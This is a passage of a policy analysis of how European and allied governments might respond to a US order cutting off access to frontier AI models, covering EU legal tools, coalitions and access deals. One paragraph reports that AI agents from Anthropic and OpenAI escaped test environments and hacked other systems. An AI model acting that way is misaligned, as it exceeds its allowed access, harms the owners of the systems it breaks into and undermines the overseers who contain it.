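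Other American demands fit the definition better. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to looser EU rules for technology companies. Schild's *US Coercion and EU Responses* classes this as coercion. A month later the Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google's AI search summaries. The Trump administration then briefly threatened to restrict access to the American market for named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, according to The Perspective's *Does Europe Always Chicken Out?* (2026).

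An AI cut-off would come much closer to coercion if Washington attached a condition. At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. The Commission would have a strong case for calling this coercion if the EU had to drop a fine on Google to become a trusted partner, but a weak one if it only had to meet security standards.

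### Why the EU has never used it

The EU has not used the instrument against anyone. It came closest to a serious test in January 2026, when President Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on eight European countries over Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days. European leaders had talked publicly about retaliating, but stock markets had also fallen and Trump cited progress on an Arctic security agreement with NATO, so it is hard to say how much the European threats contributed. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* credits the episode with reviving debate about the law. Two of the eight countries, Britain and Norway, could not have used the instrument because they are outside the EU.

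*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), offers an explanation for the EU's caution. Governments that have not faced coercion are asked to risk a trade dispute for those that have. GTPO compiled 27 public cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. No case directly targeted or particularly exposed more than seven countries, far short of the 15 needed, and 12 members appear in no case. The paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control of the response.

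Moving the first vote to Brussels would matter less for AI. An order like the one in June affects all 27 members on the same day, so every government would have a reason to care. The change also would not solve the harder problems of proving the motive and overcoming the fear of what Washington might do next.

In *Antitvångsinstrumentet*, Horn expects the costs of activating the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument to hit some members harder than others and thinks the law is most useful as a deterrent. In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf (2026) finds that the EU still has no clear guidelines for choosing countermeasures. He recommends that the EU publish more about how it would respond, target the other side's specific weaknesses and compensate the Europeans who lose most. His simulations concern China, but the advice applies equally to the United States, which has little reason to fear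 a law whose use it cannot predict. In December 2026, the Commission plans to present a solidarity mechanism for members under economic pressure, which could make some of them more willing to vote for a response.

### The AI Act as a lever

Europe can also act faster against American AI companies through the EU's AI Act, because the Commission can use it without a Council vote on another state's conduct. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

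Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research and so would not cover the incidents.

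No report links the planned investigations to the June order, and the incidents are enough to explain them. A regulator would be expected to investigate two developers whose agents had broken into other people's computers. Using the act to punish Washington would also be legally risky, because EU courts can annul a decision if the authority used its powers for a purpose other than the one they were granted for.

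The act would be a poor means of retaliation in any case. Fining Anthropic would hurt a company that opposed the June order, and pulling its models from the European market would cut off European users, as Washington did in June. The Commission has some less visible leverage because it decides how long an investigation takes and what remedies to accept. But Washington may treat even an ordinary investigation as hostile, as it did with the Google inquiry, and respond even if Brussels intended no penalty.

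### Building models or bargaining for them

The Commission first responded to the June order by asking for equal treatment, and called for cooperation a day later. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said on June 15 that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission had used almost the same words against the Diffusion framework 17 months earlier. Virkkunen also urged the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and France and Germany did the same two days later at a Paris trade fair, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

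Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about whether that was realistic. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models, because Washington can shut off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data center investment and backed by credible trade threats.

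Matching the American frontier would be difficult on Europe's planned budget. AI Frontiers expected Meta to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than three times the gigafactory budget, and Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power at a rival's data center, which would total the equivalent of €30 billion in about 27 months. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral has fallen far behind and that German power generation is back at its 1985 level.

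Airbus is also an awkward precedent. The European aircraft maker took more than 30 years to overtake Boeing in deliveries, and a good aircraft design sells for decades, while an AI model is out of date within months.

Building data centers looks much better if the aim is a decent substitute. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, one gigafactory in 2029 could train a model that matches today's frontier with less than a twentieth of the computing power needed now. That model would be three years behind the frontier, which is fine for translation or medical notes but poor for finding security flaws before attackers do. The chips would still be American, but they would keep running through a cut-off.

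Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen adds that Europe needs several developers of its own because companies may stop releasing open-weight models. China's draft controls on its largest models, published four months later, support his point.

Röttger's approach costs less, but a contract with an American developer cannot stop an export order. European governments would need a promise from Washington itself, or enough leverage to deter a cut-off. Data centers provide some leverage. AI Frontiers points out that developers are short of computing power and would treat Europe as a partner if they needed its sites. They barely need them today, with about 5 percent of AI compute in the EU. Hosting data centers also gives Europe no legal protection, because the June order covered foreigners everywhere.

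Britain's experience is also discouraging. In September 2025 it signed a technology agreement with the United States, alongside American promises to invest billions of pounds in British AI and data centers. The promised investment also gave the United States something it could withhold. Washington suspended the agreement three months later over unrelated trade complaints.

The trade threat is more substantial. The EU bought about €480 billion of services from the United States in 2024, so restricting even 1 percent would cost American companies nearly €5 billion a year. But the EU's record makes the threat hard to believe. In 2025 it prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them and accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports. The United States also supplies about a quarter of the EU's gas and much of its defense. The threat might be believable if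 Europe asked for something small, such as advance notice of a cut-off or an exemption for hospitals, but probably not if it demanded that Washington give up export controls on AI.

AI Frontiers recommends both building and bargaining, as well as working with other middle powers, including the countries that supply the chip industry. But the two strategies compete for the same scarce grid connections. European developers cannot use the capacity that a European site rents to Anthropic, unless the contract lets the government reclaim the machines when access stops. The strategies also compete for scarce public money. President Macron was still asking for more on December 3, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

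The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) that Europe should look for a course between submission and total technological independence, which she considers an illusion. The cheapest way to do this would be to keep open-weight models running on European-owned chips for essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimate for such a system is about what Portugal has offered for computing time at a single gigafactory. The system would keep a hospital's software working through a cut-off, but a power grid's security team would still want the newest American model, and Europe would have to bargain for it.

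## What makes retaliation escalate or stop

A government that wants something from Washington can offer a trade or make a threat. It loses little if Washington rejects the trade, but if Washington rejects the threat, the government has to back down or carry it out. If it carries out the threat, Washington has to decide whether to retaliate.

### How one measure leads to the next

Whether retaliation escalates depends mostly on how large each response is compared with the measure before it. Suppose a restriction costs an ally $1 billion and each response costs the other side 80 percent as much as the measure before it. The combined cost to both sides never exceeds $5 billion. If each response costs 120 percent as much, the tenth measure costs about $5.2 billion and the first ten together cost about $26 billion.

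EU law and the customary rules on countermeasures both tie a response to the size of the injury, which should keep the response no larger than the injury. But each government estimates its own injury. After a cut-off of hosted models, a European health ministry would count canceled operations, while American officials might count only lost subscriptions. If both sides try to match the harm they suffered but overestimate it by a fifth, each response will be 20 percent larger than the injury, and the retaliation will escalate without either side intending it.

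Retaliation also spreads from one field to another, which Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls horizontal escalation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes a podcast on global risks, he said that the United States could respond to an allied AI project with tariffs on unrelated goods or by cutting intelligence cooperation. In 2025, after Ontario raised the price of electricity it exported to the United States, Trump threatened higher tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum. This kind of escalation favors the state that can retaliate in the most fields, and between the United States and any one ally, that is the United States.

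Past exchanges have stopped for various reasons. China stopped raising tariffs in 2025 when there was hardly any trade left to tax. Reagan ended his pipeline sanctions through a separate agreement that let him deny making concessions. End dates also help, because a government finds it easier to let a measure lapse or extend a pause than to repeal a measure under pressure. The June order on Anthropic's models ended before anyone retaliated. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Fable 5 returned after Anthropic added classifiers, automatic filters that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If Washington was waiting for that fix, a European penalty would have done little to speed it up.

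### Six responses compared

| Response | How soon the other side feels it | Cost to the state that uses it | How easily the state can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | The same day, but without material harm | Almost none | Completely |
| Hedging | Months to years, through lost sales | Spare chips and often a weaker model | Easily at first, less so once local suppliers depend on it |
| Regulatory pressure | Weeks to months | Low, unless investors start to see regulators as political | Very easily: an official issues the permit or closes the inquiry |
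| Market exclusion | Weeks for a ban on one product, years for a new law | Local users lose the better product | Easily in law, but local suppliers will resist |
| Matching export limits | Weeks for magnets, months or years for chipmaking machines | Lost sales, and customers who find other sources | Exports can resume in days, but some customers will not return |
| Seizure | Hours | Compensation claims, no new chips, fewer foreign investors | The state can return the site, but hardly the owner's trust |

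Protest and seizure are both quick, but protest does no damage and seizure is close to permanent. Regulatory pressure comes nearest to being both harmful and reversible. A government that wants to punish without starting a long fight will probably begin there, though the other side may never notice. Starting with seizure would also be a tactical mistake, because the target would no longer have that threat to fear and the owner would have a strong reason to lock the machines.

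Hedging may provoke a reaction if it works too well, even though it looks harmless in the table. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists expected American responses to even a carefully framed allied effort, including license conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and action under Section 232, a US law that allows tariffs on security grounds. Washington has little reason to object if a ministry runs an open-weight model for translation, but it might see an allied model as capable as Mythos and outside its control as a security problem.

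### Trade for access, or bargain together?

In *Cut Off*, Leicht thinks that allies should trade for access now because their position gets worse as AI improves. The best models increasingly write the code for the next ones, so a developer that keeps its strongest coding agents to itself pulls further ahead of everyone who has to rent weaker ones. Buyers also have less market power than they had with ordinary software. A software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing, but every AI user takes up scarce chips that could serve someone else. Leicht concludes that being an interested buyer will give allies little leverage.

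If trade fails, Leicht's alternative is for several democracies to build a rival model together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, about fourteen times the planned budget of the EU's gigafactories. The largest item is $275 billion to $300 billion for some 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to hold them. Another $80 billion would go to households, industries and regions that might otherwise turn against the project. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that six months of delay would add at least $100 billion. He expects that no treasury will pay, and would rather see allies supply what American AI needs to become useful, such as drug testing, robots and factories.

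Whether retaliation escalates depends largely on how far a delay in access sets a country back. Suppose frontier AI raises output by 10 percent a year and allies always get each model six months late. They would stay about 5 percent poorer than with equal access. At 30 percent growth, the gap would be about 12 percent. The gap widens over time only if the head start speeds up the leader's own progress. Leicht thinks it could, because the leader would get patents earlier and be first to collect data from products in use. He also grants that a few months matter little for a product that takes two years to manufacture.

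He describes an American government so volatile that no economic incentive really binds it, yet he recommends deals that rely on economic incentives. He admits that this is a bet. The bet looks better if allies supply something the other side continually needs. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, describe how Ukraine lets partners train models on its drone footage but does not let them take the videos away, so a partner that leaves loses access to both existing and new footage. But they think a country so dependent on a stronger partner cannot credibly threaten to withhold access outright, and that trying would probably be self-defeating.

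Supporters of a coalition reply that the allies have not yet tried pooling their assets. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, a response to Leicht, uses Judith Dada's list of these assets from the Economist: Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent. Washington can punish the Netherlands with little harm to itself, but punishing all of these countries together would disrupt its own chip supply, its trade and its alliances in Europe and Asia. Because the assets already exist, the plan carries far less technical risk than building a new model, which the same coalition could still do if bargaining failed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) warns that such countries will become more dependent if they wait, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents for joint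 work.

The allies' best single asset, ASML's monopoly, has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and almost no influence, as guywj concedes. But Leicht would have members of the joint project withhold machines and memory only if Washington stopped selling it chips, and only until sales resumed. He calls this a coercion shield. Washington would only have to let an existing trade continue, and Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would have a reason to lobby for the allies. That seems a much better use of the leverage than demanding equal access to every model.

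Brookings is more cautious and advises against treating these supplies as leverage at all, since that would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to hold back.

#### Why a coalition might split

A coalition can fall apart even when every member would gain from its success. Suppose five countries must all withhold their supplies to regain access worth $4 billion to each, and that withholding costs each of them $0.6 billion. If a member thinks that each of the other four will hold firm with probability q, it gains by taking part when

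4q⁴ > 0.6

which is true if q is above about 62 percent. Now suppose Washington offers a private deal worth $3 billion to any member that leaves. Staying is better only if 4q⁴ − 0.6 > 3, so each member has to be 97 percent sure of each of the others. These numbers are illustrative, but the jump from 62 to 97 percent is the difficulty that Leicht and guywj both worry about. A bribe doesn't have to match what the coalition could win, because it is certain and the coalition's success is not.

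Deposits would lower the required confidence, to about 90 percent if each member put in $1 billion and lost it by leaving. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money at the start, with no way to take it back. Brookings proposes making access to shared computing and public contracts depend on continued contributions, and letting a supermajority decide major spending so that no single country can block it.

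Members of a real coalition would also differ in what they stand to lose. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they value their own ties with Washington and, in some cases, need its protection. Without South Korea, the coalition would have almost no high-bandwidth memory. Washington is also building its own group, Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling recipients that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was probably a Chinese-led organization, but the draft never names China, and its wording could also cover an allied coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the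 letter.

A broad coalition that bargains as an equal therefore seems unlikely to hold through a crisis. A smaller group with one modest demand has a better chance. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favors small coalitions built around complementary products rather than size. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could, for example, ask together for a month's warning before any cut-off. Each would have fewer partners to doubt than in a coalition of seven, and Washington could grant the request without giving up its controls.

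### Deals that raise the price of a cut-off

In a compute-for-access deal, a country hosts data centers that American AI companies need, and the companies promise to release the same models there at the same time as in the United States. Leicht suggests that the country offer cheap or guaranteed electricity. If a company breaks its promise, the host can cut the power, and the company must still pay for the idle machines. The company therefore has a strong reason to lobby Washington for an exemption before the government orders it to restrict access. Chatham House recommends a similar exchange for countries with other specialties, such as components or data.

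No such deal appears to exist yet. Leicht said in June 2026 that none of the current frameworks guaranteed access. The planned Stargate site in Norway had the beginnings of a guarantee, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over the expansion. The UAE had to work hard just to get chips and lacked the leverage to ask for more.

Cheap power alone would probably not persuade a company to sign. Halving the electricity price for a one-gigawatt site saves its owner about $220 million a year, at the $50 per megawatt-hour used earlier. If the host switched the site off for six months, the chips would lose about $4 billion in value, so the discount covers that risk only if the company thinks the chance of such a shutdown is below about 5 percent a year. Getting power sooner is worth more. Anthropic already pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a rival's machines, so it should value an early gigawatt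 far above a $220 million discount. Leicht thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Norway might manage that, but Frankfurt and Dublin could not, because the wait for a grid connection there is too long.

The guarantee also has gaps. Leicht points out that equal access would not have helped in June, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. But that was partly because Anthropic could not check nationalities. The order barred only foreigners, so with such checks American users could have kept the model while Europeans lost it. A company will also want a clause that excuses it when a government order makes it illegal to keep the guarantee, and the host would have to insist that the power goes off even then.

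Models with dangerous abilities need a different kind of agreement. Leicht expects Washington to demand security standards and limits on ties to China before it lets foreign firms use them early. Wired has reported that Anthropic's decision to give the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos helped prompt the June order, because officials alleged that SK Telecom had Chinese ties. An ally that screened its own companies to American standards would remove one reason for a cut-off, but it would also let Washington influence which of its firms can deal with China.

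Contracts can also cover smaller risks. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes gradual price increases, throttling (when a supplier sends its scarce computing power elsewhere) and a complete cut-off. The ability to switch suppliers deals with price increases, and data centers in several countries help with throttling. For a cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic machines for the most sensitive work and a friendly developer a little behind the frontier, such as Mistral, as a fallback.

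#### Notice periods and lists

Washington gives notice when it restricts hardware, such as the 90 days in the November rule, but it gave none when it restricted models in June. Even two weeks would let a hospital test a substitute and copy its records. However, an adversary could use the same two weeks to steal what it can or to train its own model on the restricted model's outputs, a method called distillation. Washington could limit the notice to verified users such as allied ministries, but developers would first have to know who those users are.

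Lists of trusted partners exist, but they are hard to rely on. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a government program that lets chosen companies use the most advanced models before public release, under criteria that are unclear to outsiders. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC in July that the administration had begun deciding who gets the newest models, though a White House official said it does not approve private companies' releases. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the related safety review is voluntary and that the White House has no plans to publish its framework.

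A place on an access list discourages an ally from retaliating because Washington can withdraw it. Access can also change quickly. The administration asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report relayed in October by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If one of the closest American allies can lose early access and regain it without any public rule changing, other governments have little basis for planning.

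#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on several communication channels this year, none of which limits export controls. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House expected a new dialogue on very powerful AI to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

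These talks could still prevent an escalation by making each side's motives clearer. If American officials can explain that they fear a particular ability, Beijing has less reason to see a restriction as a bargaining move. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the two governments go on to shared safety tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Independent auditors would certify any model that passed, including Chinese open-weight models, so governments would have less excuse to ban it. But a useful test of cyberattack skills shows what the tester worries about, which neither government will want the other to know.

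#### Who is bound by a promise

Nearly all of these arrangements depend on the current administration's promises. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and presidents mostly use executive agreements, agency rules and joint statements instead. A successor can drop most of these without asking Congress, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal and the Diffusion rule. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a data center that opens in 2028 should run for decades.

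The same administration can also change its mind. Leicht recalls that Washington's 2025 technology agreement with Britain stalled after Washington brought food safety standards into the talks, and that OpenAI retreated from its own British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. He prefers deals with companies, since their money stays in the host country when presidents change. Congress could pass a law requiring notice before any cut-off of an ally, which would do more than either kind of deal. The law would almost certainly include an exception for emergencies, and officials would call a case like the June order an emergency.

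### A cut-off of a few weeks

If Washington repeated the June order and lifted it within a month, allied governments would protest on the first day and spend more on substitutes afterward. Penalties would be unlikely because the EU's procedure takes over a year and restored access would remove the reason for them. The German Marshall Fund describes the reactions of European and other allied governments in June as mixed, which would also make joint action harder.

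The most likely trigger for another round of retaliation is the order in which users regain access to the model. In June, Mythos 5 returned first to approved US government organizations and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for selected companies. If American companies regained access several weeks before allied hospitals did, European officials could no longer treat the cut-off as an accident that affected everyone. A death that doctors traced to the loss of a model would also change the politics quickly.

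A government that went beyond protest while the models were still off would be strong evidence against this judgment. It might order a local data center to keep serving a model, or open an inquiry into a developer and openly cite the cut-off as the reason. A second order within a year would test the judgment harder than the first, because allies would be less willing to believe that Washington had simply overlooked them, though those that had prepared in the meantime would have less reason to be angry.

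### Allies shut out for good

A lasting exclusion would probably look like a permanent delay. Leicht expects new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to vetted companies, and to everyone else a few months later, when the next model has already started the same process. Each delay would have a plausible security reason, so allies might never be able to point to a day when Washington cut them off.

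Allies would first try to reduce their dependence further, with more open-weight models, more chips of their own and more public contracts reserved for local suppliers. They would then put regulatory pressure on American companies, which would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary enforcement. If the delay grew to a year and European manufacturers began losing orders because of it, governments would have a reason to use lithography and memory as leverage, perhaps starting with slower servicing of machines. Some would consider selling more to China. That threat would frighten Washington more than any of the others, but few governments would make it publicly because it would put their military protection at risk.

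Washington could set off the next round of retaliation by restricting chips for an allied AI project, because that project is the allies' hedge against US restrictions. Offering early access to one ally at a time, in return for concessions on trade or digital rules, would be just as provocative. It might split the allies, but the demand for concessions would also give the Commission the grounds it needs to call the policy coercion.

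The judgment that allies would stop at hedging and regulation depends on their staying divided. Stronger retaliation would be more likely if Japan or South Korea turned down a separate American offer, or if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea announced a joint export measure. It would be less likely if open-weight models came within a few weeks of the frontier in finding security flaws as well as in translation, because most governments would then have little left to retaliate about.

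### An exchange between Washington and Beijing

This exchange has already begun, with the November rule on remote access to chips and Beijing's conditional threat of countermeasures. Xinhua quoted the foreign ministry as saying that the American practices run counter to what the two sides had agreed, so China sees a breach of the truce. The United States says it has closed a loophole.

Beijing will probably keep talking and, if it acts, choose something small and closely matched, like its August measures on drones and American certification agencies. Restricting rare earths, its strongest option, would put the truce at risk. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

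The truce and the pause on the gallium ban both expire in January, before the mid-February license deadline for data centers. Both governments must therefore decide whether to extend the truce before anyone knows how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. A short extension into the spring would solve this timing problem and be a sign that both want to see the effects first.

American politics could push the other way. Democrats won Congress in November, and Morrison Foerster notes predictions that Congress will intensely scrutinize how the administration handles chips diverted to China. Officials who expect hostile hearings may refuse licenses they would otherwise have granted. An American ban on Chinese models would also trigger retaliation. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models and that two House committees are investigating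 Chinese ones. Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey use Chinese models and would probably lobby against a ban.

The license decisions in February and March will be the best evidence of whether retaliation will escalate. If the Commerce Department approves most of the data centers that serve Chinese companies, Beijing can call its warnings a success and do nothing more. If the department refuses most of them, a small response becomes much less likely. Renewed controls on gallium at the end of January would be an earlier sign of escalation, especially if Beijing applied them to every country to stop the rerouting that weakened the 2024 ban.
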